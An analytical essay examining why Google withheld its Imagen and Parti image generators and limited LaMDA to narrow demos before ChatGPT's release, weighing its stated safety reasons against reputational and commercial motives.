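# Google's decision to withhold Imagen and restrict LaMDA before ChatGPT

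## Google's models in 2022 and the ways a model can be released

In 2022 Google had a chatbot model, LaMDA, and two image generators, Imagen and Parti, that ranked among the strongest of their kind. It published a research paper on each but released neither image generator, and it let the public try LaMDA only through narrow demonstrations in an app, AI Test Kitchen. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, a much smaller company, released its chatbot, ChatGPT, on the open web. People inside and outside Google have since argued about whether Google lost its lead in artificial intelligence because of its caution.

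A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text, one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. During training, engineers run enormous amounts of text through it and adjust its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve the estimates. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, and both LaMDA and ChatGPT are language models with extra training to do this. These models predict likely text without checking whether it is true, so they sometimes present false statements as fact, which is called hallucination.

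A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. Imagen, described in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Parti builds a picture as a sequence of coded pieces, much as a language model builds a sentence.

### From the transformer to LaMDA

Google developed the design underlying all of these systems. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it, under the name "transformer", in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a better way to translate between languages. Many of the leading systems of the time worked through a sentence word by word. The transformer instead uses "attention", a calculation that relates the words of a passage to one another and that engineers can spread over many chips. On a standard English-to-German test, it beat the best earlier results by more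 than 2 points on BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. Google made both the method and the code freely available. OpenAI built GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on the same design, as Google pointed out in *LaMDA* (2021), the post announcing its chatbot model.

Before LaMDA there was Meena. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, described a model with 2.6 billion parameters, which they had trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Raters judged each of its replies twice: did it make sense, and was it specific to what the other person had just said? The second question is there because a trivial bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" passes the first one 70% of the time. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79%, the best rival chatbots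 56%, and people talking to each other 86%. (People rarely talk nonsense, but they are often vague.)

The team also compared versions of Meena and found that the better a version predicted unseen text, the better it conversed, in a nearly linear relationship. This suggested that Google could improve Meena with more data and a bigger model. Google did not release a demo, however. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, cited the difficulty of dealing with safety and bias, and said only that Google might share the trained model with researchers in the coming months. Google had therefore been cautious about chatbots for at least two years when the events of 2022 began.

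### How Google trained LaMDA

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was the bigger model. Its largest version has 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues trained it on 1.56 trillion words, as they describe in *LaMDA* (2022). Half of that text was dialogue from public forums, and the rest came from web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites. Over 90% of it was in English. This first stage, pre-training, took nearly 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own chips. The team estimated that it used slightly more computation than training GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time.

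Pre-training produces a model that continues text plausibly but is not yet good at conversation. The second stage, fine-tuning, relied on crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. They held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA to improve quality, and other workers then marked whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. They held another 8,000 to improve safety, and in some of them they tried to provoke the model into breaking a list of rules. The rules prohibited slurs, incitement, medical claims, financial advice and taking sides on political candidates. A further 4,000 conversations dealt with groundedness, meaning whether a reliable outside source supports a reply's claims about the world.

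The team then trained LaMDA to predict the labels that raters would give, so that the same model both writes replies and marks them. In use, it first drafts several candidate replies. The system throws out any candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, and only then ranks the survivors for quality by the formula

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that the label applies. The top candidate goes to the user. OpenAI used human ratings differently for ChatGPT. Its method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts the weights so that the model tends to write well-rated answers in the first place. In LaMDA the ratings act mostly on finished drafts, though the team also used the predicted labels to pick out cleaner dialogue for further training.

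To improve groundedness, the team taught the model to consult a search system, a calculator and a translator before it answered, because filtering cannot supply a missing fact. In one example, LaMDA's first draft of a reply about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne included the claim that she had inspired the painter Miró. The dates make this doubtful, since Miró worked until the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. Two searches found no support for the claim, and the final reply instead mentioned her practice of Japanese flower arrangement, which a museum's website supported.

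For the largest model, the scores before and after fine-tuning were as follows.

| Measure | Pre-training only (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible replies | 80.2 | 92.3 |
| Specific replies | 49.8 | 79.0 |
| Interesting replies | 15.8 | 25.7 |
| Safe replies | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Grounded replies, among those with factual claims | 57.9 | 73.2 |
| Replies with supported facts, among all replies | 41.3 | 62.3 |

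Increasing the model's size alone had done little for safety. Without fine-tuning, going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the safety score from 84.8% to 88%, while the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model reached 93.8%. The lesson from Meena, that better prediction makes for better conversation, applied to the quality of responses but didn't extend to their safety.

To compare LaMDA with humans, Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers answer the same prompts and plotted their scores on a chart, without printing the figures. The fine-tuned model came close to the workers on several measures and beat them on interestingness, though the team warned that the workers had little training and no incentive to be interesting. On safety and groundedness, the model was "still far from" the workers' level. About one in twenty of its replies failed the safety test, and more than a quarter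 of its replies with factual claims had no source behind them. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in *LaMDA*, a summary for a wider audience, point out that Google had made these two tests especially hard, so ordinary use would probably have gone better. But the people who attacked the model mostly found common faults and missed rare ones, and rare faults turn up daily in a product with as many users as Google has. The team called its work a recipe for eventual products, not a finished product. These scores date from January 2022, and later models score much higher.

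### The degrees of release

A developer can give outsiders anything from a description of a model to the model itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Each step towards openness gives outsiders more to examine but leaves the developer with less control over how they use it.

At the closed end, the developer publishes only a paper. Readers can study the method and criticize the tests, but they cannot verify the scores. Nobody outside can misuse the model, although a rival with enough chips can copy the method, as OpenAI did with the transformer. The next option is to release chosen demos. A developer that only displays samples can pick flattering or harmless ones, and Solaiman notes that a gallery of animals and human silhouettes reveals little about a model's biases. She still counts such a model as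 fully closed, and Imagen is one of her examples. A demo that accepts typed input, as those in AI Test Kitchen did, allows some probing, but both probing and misuse are limited to the task the developer has set.

With a waitlist, the developer decides who gets access and can revoke it. Those admitted can try their own prompts and report problems, while everyone else depends on their reports. The restriction is slightly imperfect because users can share passwords and screens. An open web service such as ChatGPT has no waitlist, so far more people, with far more varied purposes, look for faults, and some of them want to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation. The developer still runs the model on its own computers and can add filters or block accounts. Researchers see only the model's inputs and outputs.

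A programming interface, or API, lets outside software send the queries. This makes systematic testing practical. For example, researchers used OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models on offer, which the company had not disclosed. An API also makes abuse easier to automate, though the developer can log the traffic and limit its rate. OpenAI added an API for its image generator DALL·E 2 seven months after first opening it to users.

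Downloadable weights are a different matter, because the developer cannot take them back. Outsiders can examine the model's insides, retrain it for their own purposes and strip out its safety filters, and nobody can monitor what they do with it. The main brake is practical, since the largest models need more hardware than most people own. The start-up Stability AI meant to go gradually with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering it as a hosted service before releasing the weights; the weights leaked after 12 days. (A few groups go further still and publish the training data and code along with the weights.)

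Solaiman surveyed models from 2018 to 2022 and found that Google and its sister company DeepMind accounted for the largest number of closed models, while OpenAI most often restricted access without shutting it off. Her list is not exhaustive, and it records what companies did but not why. As she observes, a developer may withhold the means of copying a model for fear of misuse or competitors, and outsiders cannot tell these motives apart.

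### Google's AI Principles

Google had publicly stated how it would make such decisions in its AI Principles, issued on 7 June 2018. According to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, this came after more than 4,000 employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to develop AI for analysing military drone footage. The principles set seven objectives for AI: to benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available for uses that fit these aims. They also ruled out four kinds of application: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law or human rights.

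Google called the principles "concrete standards", but they leave release decisions largely to judgement. Google promised to proceed where it believed the likely benefits would substantially exceed the foreseeable risks, to test in constrained settings "in appropriate cases", and to consider how widely a technology would be used and how unusual it was. The principles did shape LaMDA, because Thoppilan and colleagues drew its safety objectives from them. But they set no score that a chatbot must reach before public release, and a manager could have cited them as easily for releasing LaMDA as against it.

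### Timeline, January 2022 to March 2023

- 21 January 2022: Cheng and Thoppilan summarise LaMDA's training and results on Google's research blog.
- April 2022: OpenAI announces DALL·E 2.
- 11 May 2022: Pichai (2022), Google's chief executive, announces LaMDA 2 and AI Test Kitchen, and Ghahramani (2022), in *Understanding the world through language*, promises gradual access for small groups.
- May 2022: Google publishes the Imagen paper and withholds the model.
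- Early June 2022: Google puts the engineer Blake Lemoine, who has argued that LaMDA is sentient, on leave for breaching confidentiality, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*.
- June 2022: Google publishes the Parti paper and withholds the model.
- August 2022: Stability AI releases the weights of Stable Diffusion.
- 25 August 2022: Google opens sign-up for AI Test Kitchen and starts admitting small groups in the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022).
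- 2 November 2022: Google previews text-to-image demos for the app, according to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories* (2022).
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 6 February 2023: Google announces Bard, a chatbot that runs on a version of LaMDA.
- 21 March 2023: Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain through a waitlist.

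## Why Google did not release Imagen and Parti

Google published its Imagen paper in May 2022, the month after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2. The researchers described the model in detail, presented tests in which it beat DALL·E 2, and explained why Google would not release it. The Parti team did much the same in June.

### How the two models work

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, by Saharia, Chan and colleagues, describes how Imagen turns a written description into a picture in stages. A text encoder first converts the description into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Imagen uses T5-XXL, an existing Google language model trained only on text, as the encoder and keeps its weights unchanged. An image model then starts from random noise and uses those numbers to produce a picture of 64 × 64 pixels. Two more models enlarge it to 256 ×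 256 and then to 1,024 × 1,024, adding detail that fits the description.

All three image models learn in the same way. The team adds noise to a real picture, the model estimates the clean original, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. To generate a new picture, the model makes such estimates over and over, removing a little noise each time. The team also blanked out the text in 10% of training examples, so that the model learned to work without a description. This allows a trick called classifier-free guidance. At each step the model estimates the noise in the picture twice, and the system combines the results:

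guided estimate = w × (estimate with the text) + (1 − w) × (estimate without the text)

When w is above 1, the result moves further from what the model would produce without a prompt. The picture fits the description better, but a high w makes the colours garish and unnatural. Saharia and colleagues found they could avoid most of this colour distortion by limiting extreme pixel values at every step. They also found that a bigger text encoder improved the pictures more than a bigger image model did.

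*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu et al., 2022) describes Parti, which treats generating an image from text as translation from words into picture codes. A component called a tokenizer learns 8,192 codes for small image patches, and can turn a 256 × 256 picture into a 32 × 32 grid of codes and back. A transformer reads the description and predicts those 1,024 codes one after another. The tokenizer converts them into pixels, and a small extra model can enlarge the result.

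Parti improved greatly with size. When prompted for a blue Porsche 356, the version with 3 billion parameters drew a clean-looking car that matched no real model, while the version with 20 billion drew the right car. But even the largest version could reliably draw the right number of objects only up to about seven, confused left and right, and drew bananas when the prompt asked for a plate without any.

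### How they compared with rivals

Both teams reported the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. To compute it, researchers run generated pictures and real photographs through an image-recognition network, then compare the average and spread of the features it picks out in each set. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. Imagen scored 7.27 on COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, without having trained on it. DALL·E 2 scored 10.39, and Parti scored 7.23 a month after Imagen.

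Saharia and colleagues acknowledge that FID doesn't fully match what people see, so they also used human raters. They assembled DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, to test colours, counting, misspellings, rare words and unlikely scenes such as a horse riding an astronaut, among other things. For each category, 25 raters compared eight unselected pictures from Imagen with eight from another model. They said which set was of higher quality and which fitted the text better, or that they had no preference. Raters preferred Imagen to DALL·E 2 on quality in all 11 categories and on fit in 7.

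Google chose the prompts and ran the comparison, and because it did not release Imagen, no outsider could repeat the test with new images. But the result on quality was consistent across very different prompts. If that result is right, Google had the leading image generation model in the spring of 2022 and decided not to turn it into a product.

### The reasons Google gave

The Imagen team first raised the risk that people could use such a model for harassment or to spread misinformation, and cited this risk in deciding to release neither the code nor a public demo. Visitors to the project's website, Google Research's *Imagen*, could only select fixed phrases to form a description, such as a raccoon in a black leather jacket riding a bike on a beach. The phrases allow 360 combinations, none of which includes a person.

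The training data was another reason. Google trained Imagen on about 860 million image-text pairs, roughly 400 million of which came from LAION-400M, a public dataset that its makers had gathered from the web with little checking. An outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in that dataset. Google had filtered only part of the training data. Saharia and colleagues wrote that the audit informed their view that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time".

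They also reported bias in the pictures Imagen produced, which tended to show people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting different professions. The evidence for this is thin, since the team called its checks small-scale and preliminary and published no figures from them. It left a thorough study to future work, partly because few methods existed for measuring bias in image generators. The only relevant number it gave was for realism. When raters saw an Imagen picture beside a real photograph, they picked Imagen's as the more realistic about 39% of the time, and about 44% when the prompts left out people (50% would mean that they could not tell the difference).

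Yu and colleagues gave similar reasons for withholding Parti's model, code and data. They feared deepfakes, or convincing fake pictures of real people, and said that nobody should use Parti to generate images of people. In informal tests, prompts about wedding clothes tended to produce feminine, Western outfits. The team had heavily filtered its main training data for explicit content. It later added LAION-400M, which improved the model but also led it to generate explicit images in some contexts. Google could have avoided that part of the danger by leaving the dataset out and accepting lower quality. Because of these concerns, the team used animals instead of people in many of its sample prompts, which kept the published pictures harmless but showed readers little about how Parti depicts people.

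Google was also cautious internally. Reviewers blocked pictures of people even in internal tests, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*. This disappointed employees, especially because rival models allowed such pictures. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing face detector worked well on them, so a filter could catch lifelike faces. Google relaxed the rule to allow pictures of people as long as their faces were not photorealistic. This reduced the risk of deepfakes but left the risk of stereotyping. On stereotyping, the update repeats the Imagen paper's findings almost word for word and adds no measurements.

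In October 2022 Google also withheld Imagen Video, which extends Imagen's method to video. The model starts with 16 frames of 40 × 24 pixels and adds frames and detail in stages to produce 5.3 seconds of high-definition video. Google Research's *Imagen Video* reports that in internal trials filters could remove much of the violent and explicit content, but stereotypes were harder to detect. Google said it would not release the model or its code until it had mitigated these concerns. Stuff's *Google withholds public access to Imagen Video AI amid misuse fears* (2022) noted that the training data again included LAION-400M. Google had cited that dataset five months earlier as a reason not to release Imagen.

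### Does the case for withholding hold up?

The papers don't set the argument out in order, but it needs four premises:

1. Image generators like Imagen can do real harm.
2. Releasing Imagen would add to that harm.
3. Withholding it would prevent the harm.
4. Preventing the harm is worth the loss of outside auditing.

There is decent evidence that the harms are real, but little about how large they are. Parti produced explicit images, and Yu and colleagues cite a blogger whose fake holiday photos, made with DALL·E 2, passed as genuine. Google published no estimate of how often its models would mislead or demean people.

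How much a release would have added depends on what people could already use, which changed quickly. GadgetGuy's *Google's Imagen text-to-image AI is too dangerous for public use* reported that OpenAI was admitting only testers and researchers to DALL·E 2 when Google announced Imagen, so an open Imagen would have given the public something new. In August Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which let anyone with a suitable computer generate pictures unsupervised, and at the end of September OpenAI dropped its waitlist. After that, Imagen would mostly have offered better pictures. The improvement would have been smaller for pictures of people, which deepfakes require and which Imagen was weak at generating.

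Saharia and colleagues contrast the value of outside auditing with the risks of "unrestricted open-access", but OpenAI's waitlist was a middle option. Neither paper explains why Google did not similarly offer a small group a filtered version in the summer of 2022.

The claim that withholding prevents harm is weaker still. Google could prevent misuse of Imagen but not of other image generators, and Stable Diffusion's weights became public only three months after the Imagen paper, so withholding Imagen delayed harm by a few months at best. Other researchers soon built on those weights. *Align Your Latents* (Blattmann et al., 2023) turned Stable Diffusion into a text-to-video model with a higher resolution than Imagen Video's, and *JVID* (2024) cites several later projects that retrained it for specific tasks. Google had also published much of Imagen's design, which would help any well-funded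 rival build a copy. The Imagen paper includes the settings of its networks and short programs for the main sampling steps.

A defender of Google can reply that a company is responsible for its own contribution, whatever others do. If some people make fake pornography with Stable Diffusion, that doesn't entitle Google to give them a better tool. This principle is sensible, and it is a strong reason not to release weights, which a company can't take back after release. But it justifies withholding on the basis of Google's responsibility, rather than the claim that withholding makes the world safer. It also allows a filtered service, since a company can limit its contribution to harm without refusing everyone access.

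The loss of outside auditing is, to my mind, where the argument is weakest.

Google withheld Imagen partly because it had not measured the model's bias properly, but withholding the model also kept anyone else from measuring that bias. The audit of LAION-400M, which Google cited as grounds for caution, was possible only because that dataset was public. Nobody outside Google could examine the 460 million pairs from its internal datasets in the same way. Google had a fairly strong case against opening Imagen to everyone in May 2022, but not for shutting out researchers. Giving a few dozen vetted researchers access would have brought much of the benefit of auditing at little extra risk.

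### From restricted demos to a paid service

Google had promised to explore a "framework for responsible externalization", a way to let outsiders examine its models without giving them unrestricted access. It took the first practical step on 2 November 2022, when it announced two Imagen demos for AI Test Kitchen, an app then available in six countries, according to 9to5Google. Slashdot's *Google's Text-To-Image AI Model Imagen Is Getting Its First (Very Limited) Public Outing* describes City Dreamer, in which users picked a theme such as pumpkins or denim and Imagen drew buildings in that style, much like those in the game SimCity. In Wobble, users designed a small monster and made it dance. Creative Bloq called the features "bizarrely specific". The narrow format made deepfakes very unlikely, but it also prevented users from checking how Imagen depicted a nurse or a chief executive.

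The slides for a February 2023 talk, *Responsible AI for Generative Models*, set out a fuller plan. Meier-Hellstern (2023), a director of responsible AI at Google Research, described a release in five stages: the development team, Google's own staff, trusted testers and partners under confidentiality agreements, a controlled introduction, and general availability. Google would accept higher risks with the groups it trusted and fix faults before the public release. This is a reasonable way to launch a product, but it does less for independent auditing, because testers who have signed a confidentiality agreement cannot freely publish what they find.

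Google then moved towards general release. In May 2023 it announced Imagen for Vertex AI, its paid cloud service for developers. In February 2024 it added Imagen 2 to its chatbot, Bard, and to a free web tool, ImageFX. Later that month it paused the generation of pictures of people after the chatbot, by then called Gemini, produced historically inaccurate ones. Imagen 3 followed in 2024 and Imagen 4 in 2025, according to the *‘Google Imagen’ directory* on Gwern.net. Google also made Imagen 4 generally available to developers that year and added an image editor, Nano Banana, to the Gemini app.

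In 2026, customers of the cloud service send prompts to Google's computers and do not receive the weights. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes filters that check the prompt and the finished picture for content such as sexual, violent or hateful material. Other filters look for lifelike pictures of celebrities and for personal information such as credit card numbers. Developers can make some filters stricter or looser and can turn off pictures of people, and Google labels the files as AI-generated in their metadata. These measures deal mainly with misuse. The guidelines still warn that the training data may lead Imagen to reproduce stereotypes, a risk that was one of Google's reasons for not releasing it in 2022.

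## Why the public got only narrow demos of LaMDA

Google was less strict with LaMDA than with its image generators. From August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, people outside the company could type to the model in AI Test Kitchen, but only through three small demos. Google gave some reasons for these limits at the time, and its executives and former employees have since added others. The later accounts do not all agree.

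### How AI Test Kitchen worked

Pichai presented the AI Test Kitchen app on 11 May 2022 at I/O, Google's yearly developer conference. Only Google staff could use it then, but Pichai said the company might later admit AI researchers, social scientists and human rights experts, BigDATAwire reported. Google opened applications to the public on 25 August. It admitted small groups of users in the United States first, according to SiliconANGLE. Australians could apply from 20 October, according to a post by the head of Google Research in Australia (Chung, 2022, *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*).

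The AI Test Kitchen app offered three demos of LaMDA. The table's examples come from the May stage presentation, which Engadget's *Google’s AI Test Kitchen lets you experiment with its natural language model* described, and from *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022).

| Demo | What the user typed | What LaMDA returned | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine It | A place | A short description of being there, with ways to explore further | The deepest part of the ocean: the user is in a submarine in the Mariana Trench |
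| List It | A goal or topic | A list of smaller tasks | Starting a garden: pick a style, plant seeds, water them, get rid of pests |
| Talk About It (Dogs Edition) | Anything | A conversation that stayed on dogs | Why dogs like to play fetch |

Imagine It and List It each accepted a wide range of subjects but returned only one kind of text. Talk About It allowed free conversation on a single subject, and Google invited users to try to steer LaMDA off it. ChatGPT let users choose both the subject and the form. Its early users had it write parody Bible verses, poetry and lines of code, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. AI Test Kitchen offered no way to request a draft letter or a summary of a report.

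Users could rate each of LaMDA's replies as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Google promised not to link the ratings to anyone's Google account and said it would use them to improve future products. "Offensive" and "untrue" roughly match the safety and groundedness that Google had trained LaMDA for. There was no button for "useful", which looks important given what Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, later admitted.

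OpenAI, by contrast, was collecting ratings on whatever people chose to ask. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, who thought the technology behind ChatGPT was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. He attributed OpenAI's advantage to releasing its models, which had given it two years of feedback from many users.

The narrow format provided some safety, since a false claim about dogs rarely hurts anyone, while an open chatbot will get questions about illnesses and real people. But the waitlist had already reduced the danger to the public, because users were few and had signed up knowing the demos were experimental. The waitlist did much less to protect Google's reputation, since one user's screenshot can embarrass a company, and keeping LaMDA to dogs made that less likely. The narrow format is therefore easier to explain as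 protection for the company than for the public, although it also gave Google a clean test of whether LaMDA could stick to a topic.

### Blake Lemoine and the internal version

Google's employees had much freer access than the public. Lemoine, the engineer Google put on leave in June, had come to believe LaMDA was sentient after talking with an internal version. By late August he no longer worked there, and the Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* (2022) presented the new sign-up page as a chance to try the model he had described. In September Pichai said on stage that LaMDA was "not sentient by any stretch of the imagination", as Robison (2022) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant proves…*.

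Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient cannot explain why the demos were so narrow, because it became public in June, after Google had shown the conversation about dogs on stage in May. The claim did give Google one more reason not to widen access. It showed that a fluent chatbot could persuade even an engineer of something its makers rejected, which a filter for forbidden words would not catch.

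### The reasons Google gave in 2022

In public, Google spoke about harm to users. Chung wrote that the company had tested LaMDA internally for a year and then had specialists attack it, a practice called red teaming. They found harmful replies that earlier tests had missed. LaMDA could stereotype people by gender or cultural background. It also had trouble telling a hostile prompt from an innocent one that used the same terms, so it sometimes failed to answer the innocent one.

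Google responded by using filters to detect words and phrases that broke its rules on sexual, hateful, violent, dangerous or illegal content and on personal information. It also used other techniques to keep the conversation on topic, and it improved the model itself. Chung wrote that these measures had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it". Neither her post nor Ghahramani's in May mentions the company's reputation.

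Google executives were franker with their own staff at an all-hands meeting about a week after ChatGPT came out. CNBC obtained an account of the meeting, which several outlets relayed. One employee asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity for Google, considering we've had LaMDA for a while?" Dean answered that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Bienasz in *'It's Super Important We Get This Right'*. According to Gizmodo, the worry was that people might stop trusting Google's search results if LaMDA produced hateful or false text.

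Another reason Dean gave was that these models "can make stuff up". If they are unsure, he said, they will tell you that elephants lay the largest eggs. According to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022), he conceded that conversational AI "really strikes a need that people seem to have". Pichai said that Google had to be "bold and responsible" and promised much more for 2023.

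A false or offensive reply can hurt both the user and the company. Dean's comparison with a start-up concerns the harm to the company. Bad advice about a drug does the same damage to the person who follows it whether Google or OpenAI supplied it, but Google has more to lose. A defender of Google could reply that people trust and use it more, so its errors would do more damage in total. That is a good argument against putting a chatbot into Search, where Dean was especially worried about bias and toxicity, but a weaker one against releasing a separate app with a waitlist.

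The remarks at the meeting are good evidence that reputation mattered, because the executives were talking to colleagues and had little to gain by admitting it. But they were also answering worried employees just after a rival's success, when it would be natural to describe a delay as prudence. There was already some evidence of how large the reputational risk was. Bienasz noted that one user had got ChatGPT to write lyrics saying that a woman in a lab coat was probably there to clean the floor. OpenAI did not seem to suffer much for it, and ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Google might have suffered more, because it had a search engine to protect and OpenAI did not.

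Google's position then changed quickly. By the start of February 2023 it had told an AI team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, according to an internal memo reported by CNBC and cited by Fortune (2023). LaMDA had probably not become much safer in two months. But waiting had become riskier for Google, and a mistake perhaps less damaging, since the public had now seen a popular chatbot get things wrong. One would expect this change if reputation and competition weighed heavily in the decision, whereas ChatGPT's success would have been a poor reason to hurry if Google had been thinking only about the safety of users.

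### An earlier refusal

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the researchers behind LaMDA, pressed Google executives to let the public use their chatbot. The executives refused, saying the technology fell short of Google's standards for the "safety and fairness" of AI systems, and both men left in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute, citing people familiar with it, and Digital Trends relayed the report in March 2023.

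This is the best support for the safety explanation because of its timing. In 2021, nobody had to explain why Google had fallen behind, and the reason matches the one Google gave in 2020 for not releasing a demo of Meena, LaMDA's predecessor. However, the evidence is second-hand and the sources are anonymous. It is also hard to say how far short the chatbot fell. Without a set passing score, the executives could have kept refusing the two researchers indefinitely.

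Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, puts more weight on appearances. In an October 2023 interview with Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, he named public relations and the memory of Tay as obstacles. Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users, and within 24 hours they had it expressing sympathy for Hitler. "PR always top of mind for leaders," Nemade said. He is convinced that Google would have kept holding back the technology if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act.

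Nemade was speaking with hindsight, and as a product manager whose product never shipped, he had some reason to blame timid leaders. But his account agrees with what Dean told the staff in 2022. It also doesn't really contradict the Journal's report, since a chatbot that insults people would both fail a fairness standard and attract bad press.

### What Dean and Pichai said later

Dean gave a fuller explanation on a podcast in February 2025 (Patel, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*). He recalled that many Google employees were stuck at home during the pandemic and enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch. But he said Google judged such systems "from a search perspective", so ideally they would be right every time, and they were not near that standard. They might also say offensive things, which Google wanted to fix before it released anything.

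LaMDA's published groundedness scores support his claim about its accuracy. But his explanation doesn't account for the timing, because Google opened Bard to the public even though it also ran on LaMDA and made things up. If Google had strictly required a search engine's accuracy, it would have had to keep waiting.

Dean then made an admission that is more damaging to Google than anything he said about errors:

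> what we didn’t quite appreciate was how useful they could be

He meant useful for tasks that nobody would give a search engine, such as writing a note to a vet or summarising a piece of text. Google was judging a new kind of product by the standard it used for search, which is mostly the wrong one for these tasks. The user knows what is wrong with the dog and can correct the draft, and can check a summary against the original.

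There are reasons to believe him. He still worked at Google when he said it, and it makes neither him nor the company look good. Google announced his departure later, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Shazeer, who had returned to Google in 2024, sat beside him and didn't dispute it. Earlier in the conversation, when Patel asked whether Google regretted publishing the transformer, Shazeer had said that "probably we did need to see the size of the opportunity", often through what other companies were doing.

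Nemade likewise said, according to the newsletter 94040's *Google*, that executives doubted whether users would be interested in a chatbot at all. His own team had ideas for products, including video game characters with complex personalities and a bot that would phone you to get you out of an awkward situation. The ideas that Kantrowitz mentions are mostly entertainment, much like chatting with Meena over lunch, and are very different from the everyday writing and summarising that Dean says people flocked to.

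Google's AI Principles required it to weigh benefits against risks, so underestimating the benefits could lead it to reject a release even if it had measured the risks accurately. AI Test Kitchen was badly suited to correcting such a mistake because people couldn't use it for their own work.

Pichai gave an account more favorable to Google in April 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint, with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the investor Elad Gil, as PPC Land reported. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he rejected the idea that Google had missed the first wave of chatbots and said it had held its system back over quality and safety. As evidence that the system existed, he cited Lemoine, who he said had in effect been talking to an early ChatGPT. The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says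 Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch* quotes him on this.

The Lemoine episode is decent evidence that LaMDA was fluent, but it doesn't help much in judging whether LaMDA was accurate or could do what ChatGPT did for its users. Pichai also has an obvious interest in presenting the delay as a choice. His account and Dean's can both be partly true, since Google did decide not to release the chatbot and did have safety concerns. But if Dean is right, Google made that decision without knowing how much it was giving up.

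### Did Google hold the chatbot back to protect Search?

The most suspicious explanation is that Google feared chatbots would hurt its main business. It earns its money largely from advertisements beside search results, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to look at those pages. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for OpenAI's coding tool Codex and earlier spent six years at DeepMind, made this charge in a post on X in August 2026. *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported his claim that DeepMind had built something similar to ChatGPT, called LMChat, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that Google shelved it because it might compete with Search. He also claimed that a rule barred DeepMind from releasing products that could disrupt Google's existing business.

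If such a rule existed, it would be strong evidence of a commercial motive. For now the only evidence for it is the word of Sottiaux, who works for Google's main rival and spoke almost five years after the events. His claim is also about LMChat, which belonged to DeepMind, while LaMDA and Meena came from Google's own researchers. A rule for DeepMind would not by itself explain why LaMDA stayed behind a waitlist. The report sets Sottiaux's claim beside Dean's remark that the company's chatbot was no better than Search, so readers could easily think the two men were arguing about the same product.

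Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, gives some support to the broader charge. Windows Central quotes him as saying that everyone at Google had tried the chatbot and probably half were "brutal skeptics", who thought it would never be safe, would always hallucinate and would undermine the search business. The other half thought it was the future of search. Suleyman, too, works for a competitor, but he describes the fear for Search as one worry among several and does not say it was decisive.

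Dean's explanation, that the chatbot was too poor to stand beside Search, is compatible with Sottiaux's, that it was too threatening to Search. People may well prefer a quick answer that is sometimes wrong to a page of links, and a company could dislike both the errors and the lost clicks. The sudden change after ChatGPT's release doesn't show which concern mattered more. Once users could leave Search for a rival's chatbot, Google could no longer protect itself by withholding its own, but the rival's release also made releasing one less of a risk to Google's reputation.

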